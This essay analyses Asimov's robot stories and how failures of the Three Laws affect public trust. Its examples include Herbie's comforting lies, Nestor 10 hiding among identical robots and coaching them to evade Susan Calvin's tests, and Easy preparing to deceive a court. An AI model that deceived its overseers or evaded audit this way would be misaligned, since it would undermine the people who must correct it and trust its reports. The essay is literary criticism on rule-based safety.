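# Stories in which the Three Laws of Robotics fail, and what the failures do to public trust

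## The Three Laws, the fear they were meant to calm, and the ways they fail

The Three Laws of Robotics are a ranked set of rules that the American science fiction writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) gave to the robots in his stories. They form part of the physical design of each robot's brain, so a robot cannot simply decide to ignore them. Asimov, in *I, Robot*, his story collection of 1950, has an engineer tick them off on his gloved fingers:

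1. "A robot may not injure a human being," nor may it, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm."
2. It "must obey the orders given it by human beings," unless an order would make it break the First Law.
3. It "must protect its own existence," but only where it can do so without breaking either of the other two Laws.

Each Law gives way to the ones above it. A robot must refuse an order to strike somebody, because the First Law outranks the Second. It must walk into a fire if a human tells it to, because obedience outranks self-preservation. The second half of the First Law, the inaction clause, obliges a robot to prevent harm that it had no part in causing. Asimov took the idea from "The Latest Decalogue", a poem in which Arthur Hugh Clough mocks people who refrain from murder but feel no duty to keep anyone alive.

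### Where the Laws came from

Asimov started writing about robots because he was annoyed by stories in which artificial beings turn on their makers. In *The Rest of the Robots*, Asimov (1964) traces this plot from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), in which a scientist's creature destroys him and his family, to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921). The play gave English the word "robot" and ends with the robots wiping out humanity. By the 1930s the science fiction magazines kept repeating the story, and he "quickly grew tired of this dull hundred-times-old tale." He also disliked its moral, that some knowledge is better left alone. He thought people who see a danger in a machine should design against it.

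Eando Binder, the pen name of the brothers Earl and Otto Binder, had already broken with the plot in January 1939 with "I, Robot", the first of a series about a kindly robot named Adam Link. Robohub's *The original “I, Robot” had a Frankenstein complex* (2022) recounts how Adam, in jail, comes across a copy of *Frankenstein* and understands why people treat him so badly. Asimov admired the story, met the brothers that May, and within days began "Robbie", about a noble robot of his own. (His publisher later used Binder's title for Asimov's 1950 collection, against his wishes.) But Asimov wanted a robot whose goodness was built in, rather than a matter of character like Adam Link's. Brown (2012), in *Asimov’s Robots Live On Twenty Years After His Death*, quotes a 1980 essay in which Asimov described his robots as "sympathetic because they couldn't help it."

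The Three Laws came out of a conversation in December 1940 between Asimov and John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Astounding Science-Fiction*. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, Asimov said that Campbell had formulated all three Laws, while Campbell held that they were already implicit in Asimov's first stories. The First Law appeared alone in "Liar!" in May 1941, and the full set in "Runaround" in March 1942. "Robbie", published in 1940, originally mentioned no Laws, and Asimov added them for the book.

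### A safeguard that is also a promise

Most of the short stories share a setting. The robots have positronic brains, globes of platinum-iridium sponge in which the creation and destruction of positrons marks out the paths of thought. Asimov admitted that he had no idea how this would work. The manufacturer is U.S. Robots and Mechanical Men, founded in 1982. Its most important employee is Susan Calvin, the first "robopsychologist", who predicts a robot's behavior from the design of its brain and investigates when it behaves otherwise. *I, Robot* is framed as her recollections, told to a reporter at the end of her career.

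In "Robbie" the company sells a mute robot nursemaid to a family named Weston in 1996. Grace Weston worries that some "little jigger" will come loose and the robot will go berserk. Her husband repeats what they learned when they bought it, that the First Law makes it "a mathematical impossibility" for a robot to harm a human being, and that a robot would stop working altogether long before that Law could fail. He shivers nervously as he says this. The neighbors, also unpersuaded, keep their children away from the house, and New York bars robots from its streets at night. Robbie later saves the Westons' daughter from a moving tractor, which wins over her mother, but between 2003 and 2007 most of the world's governments still ban robots from Earth for every purpose except scientific research.

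Calvin blames the ban on labor unions worried about jobs, religious objections, and the arrival of a robot that could talk. No accident causes it. Underlying the opposition is what Asimov called the Frankenstein complex, the public's fear that robots will turn on their makers. Robohub distinguishes it from the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at a machine that looks almost human. The Frankenstein complex applies to any intelligent robot, whatever its shape. Whether real people suffer from it has long been disputed, but people in the stories plainly do. In "Robot AL-76 Goes Astray" (1942), a harmless robot built for the Moon gets lost in rural Virginia, and the people it meets run away, one of them after shooting at it. The one man who stays to talk does so partly because his legs have given out and partly because he remembers hearing somewhere that robots cannot harm human beings.

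The engineers use the Laws as a safeguard, and the company also uses them as a promise to the public. Its business depends on people believing that promise, which sometimes affects how robots are designed. In "Runaround," the heroes find early talking robots that address everyone as "Master" and will not move unless a person is riding on their shoulders. One of the men guesses that the makers, facing the ban, wanted "to sell the notion of safety," but the attempt did not help them.

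A safeguard fails when somebody gets hurt. A promise fails when people stop believing it, which can happen with nobody hurt at all, and which may never happen if a death stays secret. So a good deal turns on revelation, the moment at which people outside the circle of makers and officials learn that the Laws have failed. It also matters what kind of failure they learn about. There are six:

- Conflict between Laws: two Laws, or two demands of the same Law, press on the robot with equal force, and it stalls or behaves absurdly.
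- Alteration: somebody changes the wording or the strength of a Law, as when the makers of a few robots in "Little Lost Robot" leave out the inaction clause.
- Robot's ignorance: the robot does harm without knowing it, because it lacks some fact about what it is doing.
- Redefinition of terms: the robot keeps the Law but takes "human being" or "harm" in a new sense, or, under the later Zeroth Law, puts humanity ahead of the individual.
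- Absence of the Laws: the robot never had them, or has lost them.
- Excess of protection: the robot guards people from harm so thoroughly that it takes away their freedom.

### Two robots caught in a conflict

"Runaround" takes place on Mercury in 2015. Gregory Powell and Michael Donovan, who test new robots for U.S. Robots, find that the equipment shielding their station from the Sun is failing and that they need selenium to repair it. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to a selenium pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy has not come back. He is running in circles around the pool, and when the men get near him he staggers as if drunk and recites Gilbert and Sullivan.

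Powell works out why. Each Law sets up a "potential" in a positronic brain, a push of a certain strength, and the robot follows the strongest push rather than consulting the Laws in order. Donovan gave his order casually, so the Second Law's push toward the pool is weak. Speedy is an extremely expensive model, so the company has strengthened his Third Law, and his push away from danger is unusually strong. Volcanic gas near the pool contains carbon monoxide, which eats away iron, and the danger grows as he approaches. If *S* is the strength of the order and *T(r)* is the strength of the danger at distance *r* from the pool, Speedy advances when he is far away and *T(r)* is less than *S*, and retreats when he is close and *T(r)* is greater. At the distance where *T(r) = S* he can do neither, and the points at that distance form a circle.

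The men first try to break the balance by throwing jars of oxalic acid, which gives off more carbon monoxide in the heat. This raises *T*, and Speedy backs away, but only to a new point of balance. When the gas drifts off, he returns. Powell sees that adjusting either push will only move the circle, so he walks out into sunlight that his suit can withstand for about twenty minutes, goes too far to get back alone, and calls for help. The First Law overrides the other two, and Speedy carries him to safety. The men then send Speedy to a different pool, this time with orders to get the selenium at all costs, and he returns in forty-two minutes.

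If the Laws were strictly ranked, the Second would have overridden the Third at every distance, and Speedy would have gone straight to the pool. He gets stuck because the Laws in his brain differ only in strength, and the company narrowed that difference by strengthening the Third Law to protect an investment. It had mentioned the change in its advance notices for the model. The two men are the only witnesses, and Donovan dreads becoming a laughingstock as well as dying.

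"Liar!", set in 2021, has more at stake for the company. Building a positronic brain takes 75,234 operations, and an unknown error somewhere among them has produced Herbie, a robot who can read minds. Four people know: Calvin, the research director Alfred Lanning, the mathematician Peter Bogert, and the young company officer Milton Ashe. Bogert proposes that they keep it from everyone else, including their own staff. Calvin agrees, pointing out that propaganda against robots has been growing and that propagandists could exploit news of a mind-reading robot if it got out before the company had the problem under control.

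Herbie can see people's feelings, so he knows that words can hurt them, and he counts hurt feelings as harm under the First Law. He therefore tells people what they want to hear. He tells Calvin that Ashe, whom she secretly loves, loves her, and he tells Bogert that Lanning has resigned and that Bogert will succeed him. Then Ashe mentions to Calvin that he is about to marry someone else, and Bogert, sure of his promotion, defies Lanning. When Bogert and Lanning together demand the truth from Herbie, he falls silent, because either answer would hurt one of them.

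Calvin, humiliated, uses this against Herbie. He knows which step in the assembly went wrong. Telling Lanning and Bogert would hurt them, because a machine would have solved what they could not, but keeping the answer from them would also hurt them, because they want it. She repeats both halves of the dilemma to him until he screams and collapses for good.

The First Law works in Herbie throughout, and it makes him lie, so three of the leading experts on robots cannot believe him on any subject that matters to them. Lanning calls a robot of that type worthless and walks out, and the explanation of the error is lost with Herbie's mind. The public hears nothing until more than thirty years later, when Calvin, now old and with nothing left to lose by it, tells the reporter.

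Asimov wrote three stories in which robots disregard the Laws outright, but he kept them at the edge of his work. In "First Law" (1956), Donovan tells a barroom tale about a robot on Titan that left him to die in a storm because it was protecting its own offspring. In Donovan's joke cover-up, nobody has heard of the model because the makers withdrew it at once and its detectors were a military secret. Asimov said he was being funny at his robots' expense and disclaimed responsibility for anything Donovan said. In the grimmer "Sally" (1953), self-driving cars with positronic brains turn on a man who comes to steal them. "Cal", a late comic piece collected in *Gold*, has a robot narrator who cares more about becoming a writer than about the Laws. None of the three explains how the safeguard gave way, so they reveal little about how such rules break down.

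### Can rules keep a robot safe?

In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part article for computer professionals that he finished in January 1994, Roger Clarke (1993) treated Asimov's robot stories as a long thought experiment about a design. He concluded that, taken together, the stories refute Asimov's initial idea that a set of written rules could reliably constrain robots.

He first argues that orders have to be interpreted, which takes judgment. In one story a man tells a robot to pull a control bar "firmly", and the robot, far stronger than he is, bends the bar and ruins the experiment. Even Robbie uses judgment when he knocks the breath out of the little girl to save her from the tractor, because the text of the First Law gives him no scale for comparing the small harm with the large one. A robot that may weigh harms in this way may also overrule the people giving it orders whenever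 it judges that the First Law requires it.

Attempts to repair the Laws create new problems. Asimov's later robots avoid Herbie's paralysis by choosing at random between equal harms, but this makes their choices unpredictable. Clarke also tried to write down the further rules that the stories leave unstated. These included rules that no robot may act unless the Laws govern its actions and that no robot may help to build a robot without them. The longer list lost the simplicity that had made the original three so appealing. Clarke added that no robot can guarantee its own compliance, so people have to design, maintain and audit it.

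The stories cannot show how often the Laws would fail, because Asimov needed things to go wrong. He said himself that the Laws contained "just enough ambiguity" to keep supplying him with plots. The stories can still describe failures that involve no broken part, and Speedy's is a good example. Clarke's points about language and judgment are even stronger, because they don't depend on the stories.

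Asimov's own view of the Laws was more modest than the one Clarke attacked. He regarded them as the principles behind any decent tool, which should be safe to use, do its job unless that endangers the user, and last unless safety or the job requires its destruction. In 1964 he wrote that knives have hilts, stairs have banisters, and pressure cookers have safety valves. Sometimes these safeguards are not enough. Safety in a robot "may not be perfect", but it would be as complete as engineers could make it.

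As a standard for engineers, the Three Laws survive most of Clarke's objections, since a safety valve is worth having even if it sometimes sticks. But when George Weston bought Robbie, he came away believing that harm was mathematically impossible, and a customer who has been told that has no reason to forgive the first robot that does harm.

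## "Little Lost Robot": a secret change to the First Law

"Little Lost Robot", which Asimov published in *Astounding* in March 1947, begins when one of twelve robots with an altered First Law disappears. U.S. Robots has built all twelve by 2029, and they work, even though the company assured the Westons when it sold them Robbie that a robot would stop working long before anything could alter its First Law.

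The robots belong to Hyper Base, a military research station among the asteroids, where physicists are developing an engine for travel between the stars. The project takes more than eighty percent of the government's spending on scientific research. The base's commander, Major-General Kallner, has stopped all work, sealed off the surrounding space, and sent for Susan Calvin and the mathematician Peter Bogert. He then has to explain to Calvin why one missing robot matters.

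### Why Hyper Base wanted the change

Technicians at the base often worked in gamma radiation. A person could stand in a moderate field for half an hour without injury, but gamma rays destroyed a positronic brain. Whenever a man stepped into a field, the nearest robot ran in to drag him out. If the field was very weak, the robot succeeded, and work stopped until somebody cleared all the robots away. If the field was slightly stronger, the robot collapsed before reaching him, and the base lost a machine that was expensive and hard to replace.

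When the staff argued with the robots, the robots replied that a man who could safely stay for half an hour might forget the time and stay for an hour. The staff pointed out that the robots were risking their own existence on a remote possibility, and gave them strict orders to keep out. Neither worked, because the First Law overrides both obedience (the Second Law) and self-preservation (the Third). The First Law sets no level below which a robot may ignore a risk to a person, so the robots went on destroying themselves to rescue people who were in no danger. Kallner says the base has had two accidents in all its work with radiation, neither of them fatal.

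This was an excess of protection, and the base dealt with it by alteration. On a government order, U.S. Robots made a few brains that contain only the first half of the First Law: "No robot may harm a human being." A robot without the inaction clause can see a man standing in a gamma field and leave him there. (The New Law robots in Roger MacBride Allen's novels lack the same clause, as The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction points out, but their makers drop it openly.)

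### A secret between the government and the company

Kallner tells Calvin that there has always been strong opposition to robots on Earth. He says the government's only defense against these "Fundamentalist radicals" is that robots are always built with an unbreakable First Law. Because that defense depends on there being no exceptions, the twelve at Hyper Base defeat it.

Bogert privately tells Calvin the company's side. The government offered U.S. Robots a fortune for the modified robots and threatened antirobot legislation if the company refused. So the officials who were assuring the public that robots were safe were ready to side with the opponents of robots unless the company made some that were less safe. In return, they swore that they wanted only twelve, would use them only at Hyper Base with full precautions, and would destroy them once the engine was finished. They also insisted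 on secrecy. Bogert thinks a leak would do far more damage to the company than to Kallner or the government.

The partners take several steps to hide the change. The modified robots belong to a model called the NS-2, or Nestor, and the company leaves the serial number off every NS-2 so that the twelve don't stand out. It ships them to the base in batches of normal ones and gives them the strictest instructions never to reveal the modification to anyone without authorization. The robots at the base need etheric physics, the science behind the engine, but men working with normal Nestors elsewhere might wonder why their robots knew the subject. The company therefore gives all Nestors only the ability to learn it, and the technicians at Hyper Base teach it to theirs.

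Nobody told Calvin, the company's head psychologist, about the change. She says U.S. Robots had no right to modify brains this way without a psychologist's approval, and that she would have resigned. Bogert answers that her resignation would not have helped.

### One robot among sixty-three

The robot Nestor 10 went missing because Gerald Black, a young physicist, lost his temper with it. Black had broken a piece of equipment, fallen five days behind, and received no mail from home for a couple of weeks. Nestor 10 kept urging him to repeat an experiment he had abandoned. Black called the robot a string of names and told it to go lose itself, and it took this as an order.

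A cargo ship had landed the day before to deliver the last two modified Nestors, and it still carried sixty-two normal ones bound for elsewhere. When Kallner's men failed to find Nestor 10 anywhere, they counted the robots on the ship and found sixty-three. Nestor 10 had been at the base for only a month, so he showed no wear. Kallner asked each of the sixty-three whether it had worked at Hyper Base, and all of them said no. The 2004 film *I, Robot* reuses this scene of a robot hiding among its doubles.

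Blum (2016), in *Robots, Slaves, and the Paradox of the Human Condition*, observes that Nestor 10 has to see himself as a member of a group to hide this way. A machine that only carried out commands would have no reason to consider where the others were. The people who kept the secret had also made his task much easier. They had removed the numbers that would have identified him, and they had already trained him to conceal what he was when Black's order made him conceal his location as well. The order was as urgent as possible and came from the person with the most authority over him, so according to Bogert nobody can now cancel it by speaking more forcefully or pulling rank.

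Calvin interviews all sixty-three robots in five hours and cannot tell them apart. Bogert studies the recordings and finds every variation in wording and timing within the normal range. A finer analysis would need computers, but he decides against using the base's because there is "too much danger of leakage." The workmen building sixty-three wooden cells for the search, each with a photocell, wonder what they are for. Black tells an electrician named Walensky that the visitors from Earth want to design robots that can stand up to gamma rays. Walensky suspects that somebody had a friend in Washington, but he does not much care as long as he gets paid. Black is content to let the story spread because it is close enough to the truth to satisfy people.

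The men's ordinary reluctance to complain had done some damage before that. Black admits that he and his colleagues find the Nestors annoying. The robots obey, but they stay calm when the men are on edge, and they tell a man when they think he is wrong. The men had not told Kallner any of this because they did not want to lose the robots and were not sure how he would receive minor complaints.

### The scandal and the robot

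People at Hyper Base fear both that the public will find out about the modified robots and that the missing one will hurt somebody. Kallner talks mostly about the public finding out. He says he does not dare let the cargo ship leave because the existence of such robots might become general knowledge. Bogert agrees. He tells Calvin that the first modified Nestors arrived nine months ago and that even the present trouble "involves merely fear of discovery and not danger to humans."

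Calvin first tells them to destroy all sixty-three robots, which would deal with both fears at once. Bogert objects that the robots cost $30,000 each and that U.S. Robots would not like it. The total would be $1.89 million. Neither man compares this with the cost of keeping the government's largest research project idle, or with the ruin Bogert expects from a leak.

Calvin is far more worried about the robot than about the scandal. She argues that every living thing resents being dominated, and resents it more when the master is inferior. Robots are physically, and to some extent mentally, superior to people, and only the First Law makes them submit. Without it, she says, the first order anyone gave a robot would end in that person's death. Bogert replies that she is showing a "Frankenstein Complex". He says the company has modified the Law without removing it, and that the brains are less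 stable than before but still within the border of safety. He challenges her to name one way in which a modified robot could harm a human being, however much it wanted to.

She asks him to imagine a modified robot that drops a heavy weight over a man, knowing that it is strong and quick enough to snatch the weight away in time. Letting go does not break the altered Law, because the robot can still prevent any harm. Once the weight is falling, gravity is the active force. The robot can then change its mind and do nothing, which the altered Law allows, so the man dies without the robot ever breaking the Law.

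A robot with the full First Law could also let go of the weight, but the inaction clause would then require it to catch the weight. The physicists thought of the clause as a duty to rescue people from outside dangers such as gamma rays. Calvin's example shows that it also requires a robot to protect people from dangers the robot itself has created. Without the clause, the First Law forbids only harm that the robot intends or expects when it acts.

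Bogert calls this "an awful stretch of imagination", and he has a point. A robot that intended from the start to let the weight hit the man would be doing harm by dropping it, and even the altered Law should prevent that. To kill him, the robot would have to change its mind in the second or so while the weight is falling. Calvin thinks resentment could cause this, particularly if a man the robot considers its inferior has just sworn at it.

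Clarke took the falling weight as evidence that putting only part of a safety rule into a machine is risky, and as another reason to audit robots. Secrecy had made such an audit nearly impossible at Hyper Base. Kallner knew how many altered robots he had, but he could not tell them from the others.

### How Calvin finds him

Calvin tests the robots by having a weight drop toward a man in a chair, with a force beam knocking it aside at the last moment. The sixty-three robots watch from their cells, and photocells record how fast each one moves to save him. Every robot springs forward in all ten trials. Sixty-two of them cannot help it, even after they must have realized that the man is safe. Nestor 10 could stay in his seat, but he chooses to jump with the rest. Bogert had hoped that surprise would slow him down on the first trial, but it does not, because a robot's voluntary reactions are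 about as fast as its involuntary ones.

Calvin next tries to convince Nestor 10 that imitating the other robots would kill him. She has high-voltage cables laid between the robots and the man, and tells the robots that touching them means death. Bogert objects to destroying two million dollars' worth of robots until she explains that a relay will cut the current. A normal robot should run into the cables anyway, because the First Law outranks the Third. Nestor 10 has no duty to rescue anyone and no order to move, so the Third Law should keep him in his seat. When the weight falls, all sixty-three robots stay seated.

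She questions the robots one at a time, and the first twenty-eight all give the same explanation. A robot that died on the cables could not save the man, and it would no longer be there to protect some other master who might later come to harm. The twenty-eighth robot says they were talking the night before and one of them had the idea, but he does not know which. Nestor 10, unable to copy the normal robots this time, had persuaded them to act as he would.

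Nestor 10's argument is consistent with the First Law, since a robot cannot be obliged to do the impossible. Clarke points out that the wording of the Laws does not settle such a case, and that the outcome depends on how well the robot can judge its chances. The same argument might have spared Hyper Base some of its original trouble. In the stronger gamma fields, the old robots were collapsing before they reached the technicians, the same kind of useless sacrifice that Nestor 10 talked the others out of. The argument would not have helped in the weakest fields, where a robot could complete its rescue. Nobody in the story notices that a robot found this partial solution in one evening without changing the Law.

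Relations among the humans now break down. Calvin wants the robots kept apart, but Kallner says he cannot house sixty-three of them separately. She again demands that he destroy them all, and threatens to resign and "make this whole matter public" if he refuses. He tells her that one word would put her in prison. She had shown little interest in the scandal before, but it is the only danger that moves the two men, so she uses it to try to make them deal with the robot. As they argue, Black reports that somebody has been scratching at the lock of the ship's robot compartment from the inside. Calvin expects Nestor 10 to seize the ship. Bogert has finished the study of the altered brain she asked for, which shows a very small chance of breakdown under extreme circumstances. He refuses to let her see it because he does not want to give her "ammunition".

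The solution comes from the physics lessons. Normal Nestors can detect radiation but cannot tell what kind it is. Only robots trained at Hyper Base can, and the company left the training to the base because it feared that a model with built-in knowledge would arouse suspicion. As a result, this training is the only difference between Nestor 10 and the others that does not involve the First Law.

For the last test, Bogert warns each robot separately that there will be gamma rays between it and the person in danger, and that gamma rays will kill it. The robots wait in closed-off cells where they cannot confer. Calvin sits in the chair herself. When the weight drops, Black floods the space between her and the robots with harmless infrared. Sixty-two robots detect radiation, take it for gamma rays, and stay where they are, following the reasoning that Nestor 10 taught them. Nestor 10 recognizes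 the infrared. He assumes that the others will rush to save her, as the First Law requires, and gets up to do the same. He takes two steps before he remembers that the others cannot recognize infrared.

Calvin calls the robot to her. He comes slowly, muttering that he is powerful and intelligent and that a weak, slow master has found him. His arm falls on her shoulder, and she collapses under his weight. Black turns on a real gamma field for five seconds, long enough to destroy him without hurting her.

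The critic Donald Palumbo, in an essay on Asimov's robots, describes this as an attempt to kill her. Calvin herself says she was not exactly attacked, because what was left of the First Law was still holding the robot back. In any case, he laid hands on her rather than using the loophole she had described to Bogert, and even the altered Law should have prevented that if he meant her harm. This fits her broader fear that resentment would wear away the part of the Law he still had. Only one robot behaved this way, and when Bogert interviewed the other modified Nestors at the base, they were if anything friendlier than normal. Still, the breakdown Bogert had considered unlikely happened within nine months, in a group of twelve.

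### Was the public wrong to be afraid?

Aberystwyth University quotes Asimov's definition of the Frankenstein complex as "the unreasoning human fear of robots". According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Frankenstein Monster*, he introduced the term in this story. The story is a strange place for it, because Bogert uses the term to belittle the person who understands robots best. Her fear follows from what she knows about the altered brain, and she turns out to be right.

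The public does not know about the change to the First Law. The opponents of robots never appear in the story, and nothing suggests that they suspect it. The story gives little support to fears about the ordinary robots that the company sells. The sixty-two normal Nestors jump up ten times in a row to save a man who is in no danger, and they sit still in the later tests only because they believe that a rescue is impossible. But anyone who doubts the government's claim that every robot has an unbreakable First Law is correct. Those who believe the claim have been deceived and have no way to find out.

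The critic Gorman Beauchamp went further in 1980, arguing that Asimov's robot stories give people more reason to have the Frankenstein complex instead of refuting it, and that Asimov's machines differ little from Mary Shelley's monster. "Little Lost Robot" supports his argument if Calvin is right that only the First Law stops a robot from killing the first person to give it an order. People would then have a single safeguard against every robot, and a government can pay to have it weakened. Yet Calvin is not consistent about robots. In the interview that frames the book, she calls them "a cleaner, better breed than we are."

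Blum compares the Three Laws to slave laws, which exist to keep one group serving another. The robots at Hyper Base call people "master", and Calvin and Bogert call the robots "boy". On this reading, the danger comes as much from how people use robots as from the robots themselves, and Nestor 10 is dangerous because men have made him clever, taken away part of his concern for them, and then abused him. The public would have good reason to worry about both such a robot and the people in charge of him.

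Those people are never held publicly accountable. The cargo ship leaves with its sixty-two normal robots and an official story to explain its two-week delay. Kallner agrees to destroy the remaining modified Nestors and says that the base will make do with normal robots "or, if necessary, do without", so the change was less necessary than the government had claimed. Calvin does not carry out her threat to go public, but twenty-eight years later she tells the story to the reporter, whose news service can reach three billion people.

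## "Galley Slave" and "Lenny": a company defends robots accused of doing harm

U.S. Robots is usually secretive, as at Hyper Base, but it cannot silence a man who takes it to court. In "Galley Slave", published in *Galaxy* in December 1957, the sociologist Simon Ninheimer sues the company for $750,000, claiming that one of its robots rewrote his book and destroyed his reputation.

The trial takes place in 2034, behind closed doors and without a jury. The company has enough influence to arrange this, and nobody tries hard to stop it. Northeastern University, where Ninheimer teaches, fears that an antirobot riot could turn into an antiscience riot. The judge, Harlow Shane, wants the case to end quietly because he would rather not antagonize either side. The company therefore has to convince only the judge, but he knows so little about robots that he asks Alfred Lanning, the company's research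 director, to recite the Three Laws.

### The professor's claim

The robot is EZ-27, known as Easy, which is seven feet tall and proofreads. The law keeps robots out of public buildings on Earth, but a private university may use one in a single room for academic work. Lanning leased Easy to Northeastern for only $1,000 a year. He told a university committee that other institutions would follow its example, and that the public's objections to robots would then break down in stages. The committee voted thirteen to one to accept Easy, with Ninheimer opposed.

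After months of avoiding the robot, Ninheimer suddenly lets him correct the galleys of *Social Tensions Involved in Space-Flight and Their Resolution*, which took Ninheimer eight years. (Galleys are long printed sheets on which authors mark corrections before the printer makes up the pages.) The finished book badly misrepresents other scholars. One of them, Speidell, telephones to ask whether Ninheimer has gone insane. According to the book, Speidell argues that criminal personalities do not exist and that the police are the real criminals.

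Ninheimer testifies that Easy admitted making the changes and justified them by the inaction clause. By his account, Easy reasoned that the original passages were unflattering to certain groups of people, who would suffer once the book circulated, and that harming its author was the lesser evil. Ninheimer's lawyer concludes that U.S. Robots built a machine that had to rewrite books to suit its own idea of what was right, and passed it off as a proofreader.

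The accusation is clever because it doesn't require Easy to have broken any Law. Easy would only have counted an unflattering passage in a work of sociology as harm. Herbie did something similar in "Liar!", but he could read minds, while Easy would have had to predict hurt feelings from a page of print. Calvin tells the company's lawyer that Ninheimer is committing perjury, since Easy's brain cannot judge matters as abstract as the effect of a sociology textbook on the groups it describes.

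### Why a judge might believe him

U.S. Robots could survive losing $750,000. Scott Robertson, who owns most of its stock, worries more about lasting damage to its public relations. A defeat would also make it harder for Lanning to place robots in other universities. Robertson thinks the defense is airtight, because the Laws make it impossible for Easy to have done what Ninheimer describes.

The company's lawyer answers that the case is airtight to a robotics engineer. Everyone qualified to testify about Easy's mind works for the defendant, and Calvin admits that her proof is too complex for a layman. The judge will have to decide whether a robot misbehaved or a respected scholar wrecked his own career on purpose. Both seem unlikely, and the lawyer expects him to "decide in favor of the man." Lanning protests that the company knows what is impossible for a robot, while nobody knows what is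 impossible for a human mind. He is right about Easy, but the judge cannot verify what the company knows.

Some of the facts also look bad for the company. The low rent suggests that it needed somewhere to test an unproven model. The robot, Easy, is the twenty-seventh of his type, and the first twenty-six were not complex enough for the job. Robertson calls the early work on these brains "hit-and-miss", and the lawyer warns him that saying so on the stand would lose them the case.

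When the judge asks whether the Laws are built into every robot, Lanning replies, "Into every one." Calvin, sitting beside him, knows about the altered robots at Hyper Base. If the base kept its promise to destroy them, Lanning's answer may be true by 2034. A judge who knew about the altered robots would still have reason to discount the company's assurances.

Clarke observes that legal responsibility for any harm done by U.S. Robots' machines is fairly easy to assign, because the company leases its robots and remains their owner. This holds in "Galley Slave", where nobody argues that the university should pay. But settling who is responsible does not help the court find out what happened, because the only witness apart from Ninheimer is the robot Easy, and the law does not accept a robot's testimony.

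### The trap

Easy will not talk about the book anyway. Calvin has questioned him on related subjects and measured how his hesitation grows as she gets closer to it. She concludes that Ninheimer ordered him to make the changes and then to keep quiet, using the First Law to enforce the second order. Ninheimer had read one elementary book on robotics and realized from it that the company would detect any attempt to make Easy forget, so he told Easy that talking would cause Ninheimer to lose his job.

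Robertson suggests telling Easy that his silence is harming U.S. Robots. Calvin explains that the First Law, unlike ordinary law, does not treat a corporation as a person. She refuses to force an answer out of Easy because the attempt could damage his brain.

The company's lawyer first tries circumstantial evidence. Ninheimer scolded his assistant, Jim Baker, for looking at a few of Easy's corrected sheets. He also threw away Baker's duplicate set of galleys, from which he could have taken clean sheets to replace any he had tampered with. The judge forbids this line of questioning and says such desperation can only weaken the company's case.

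On the second day the lawyer brings Easy into the courtroom, supposedly for demonstrations, and calls Ninheimer as his own witness. The lawyer politely suggests that $750,000 is a great deal for a man who could not expect to earn more than $150,000 in the rest of his life. Ninheimer replies that he has lost much more than earnings. He says sociologists will call him a fool or a maniac for generations, because some people will never believe that a robot made the insertions. Easy then rises and begins to explain that he made them. Ninheimer shouts that Easy was instructed to keep his mouth shut, and when the judge asks what he means, Ninheimer confesses.

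Speedy circled on Mercury because of the same balancing of potentials. The threat to Ninheimer's job had pushed Easy toward silence, and Calvin could not safely overcome that push. When Ninheimer described the loss of his reputation, his purpose in life and his memory after death, he pushed Easy more strongly toward speech. But Calvin tells Ninheimer afterward that the robot was going to take all the blame and deny that the professor had any part in it. If Ninheimer had let Easy finish, the robot's lie would have supported the case against U.S. Robots.

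The company is therefore gambling on its opponent's distrust of robots. Calvin has guaranteed the lawyer that Ninheimer will expect Easy to save himself at a human's expense, as a person might. The judge never hears about the gamble. He rightly believes that the trick prevented a miscarriage of justice, but he does not know how close the robot came to causing one.

Lanning had assured the university that a robot is far more reliable than a human. Blum comments that this can be true only of a mindless proofreader. Easy corrects spelling perfectly but would have deceived a court out of concern for the man who framed him, so the rule against robot witnesses is sensible.

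### What Ninheimer was afraid of

Ninheimer tells Calvin that he wanted to destroy U.S. Robots. Money was not his motive, since winning would also have ruined his career. He expects machines to take scholars' work from them, as they have already taken the potter's clay. He says a book takes shape through the author's repeated handling of it, including the correction of galleys. Easy takes over the galleys, and later robots, he predicts, will write, search the sources and perhaps draw the conclusions, leaving the scholar only "the barren decisions concerning what orders to give the robot next."

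Ninheimer fears that robots will do exactly what Lanning promises. He does not expect Easy to hurt anybody, so his fear is not the Frankenstein complex, and no proof that robots are safe could have won him over. He had argued openly against hiring Easy and lost by thirteen to one, but a robot that tampered with books might turn the public against the whole company. His readiness to ruin himself also made the lie easier to believe.

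Calvin objects that typewriters and printing presses also took something away from writers. The professor answers that they took a part and that robots would take everything. She leaves trying not to feel sorry for him, but does not entirely succeed. Blaha (2019), in *The Robot Stories by Isaac Asimov*, singles out the story as ambivalent about whether robots will ultimately benefit people. Personal Anthology's *‘Galley Slave’ by Isaac Asimov* (2023) connects the professor's fear with the debate over ChatGPT, but notes that Easy was built to correct writing, not to produce it from a prompt.

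Asimov shared some of Ninheimer's feelings. The idea came to him after the editor of *Galaxy* asked for a story while he was busy with the galleys of a biochemistry textbook. When the editor asked whether somebody else could read them, Asimov replied that he couldn't trust them to anyone else. He later named "Galley Slave" his favorite story about Calvin.

After winning the case, U.S. Robots decides against a countersuit and offers to help keep Ninheimer out of prison. The university keeps Easy at a much higher rent. Calvin expects "certain underground publicity" about the trial to help the company place a few more robots of the same model. Because the trial was closed to the public, a defeat would have done limited damage, and after the verdict the company could choose how much of the story to spread.

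### Lenny breaks a man's arm

In "Lenny", which appeared in *Infinity Science Fiction* in January 1958, the injury is real. The trouble starts with weekly public tours of the U.S. Robots plant, which the company hopes will make people less afraid of robots and lead a few to take up robotics as a career. Lanning complains that most visitors come for the thrill. One robot can only step forward, shake hands and say it is pleased to meet them, but mothers snatch up their children when it does.

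On one tour, a sixteen-year-old boy plays with a keyboard that a technician has left on. He unknowingly scrambles the design of a robot meant to mine boron in the asteroid belt. The prototype, LNE, puts a finger in its mouth and says, "Da, da, da, goo." Calvin names the robot Lenny, refuses to let her colleagues dismantle him, and spends the next month teaching him to raise his hand and say a few words.

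The staff start betting on whether Lenny can talk. Charles Randow, a young computing technician, sneaks into the laboratory with a stolen key to find out. He questions the robot, yells at it, and then pretends to throw a punch. Lenny brushes the arm aside and breaks it. Randow sets off the "Robot out of control" alarm, which the government had insisted on and nobody has used before.

Lanning had been saying that everyone on Earth ought to know by now that the Three Laws are a perfect safeguard. After the injury, he immediately concludes that Lenny has no First Law. He doubts the company can keep the injury secret, and he fears that "even one exception" could force it to close. He wants the company to announce that it has destroyed the robot, explain the circumstances, and hope people will believe such an injury can never happen again.

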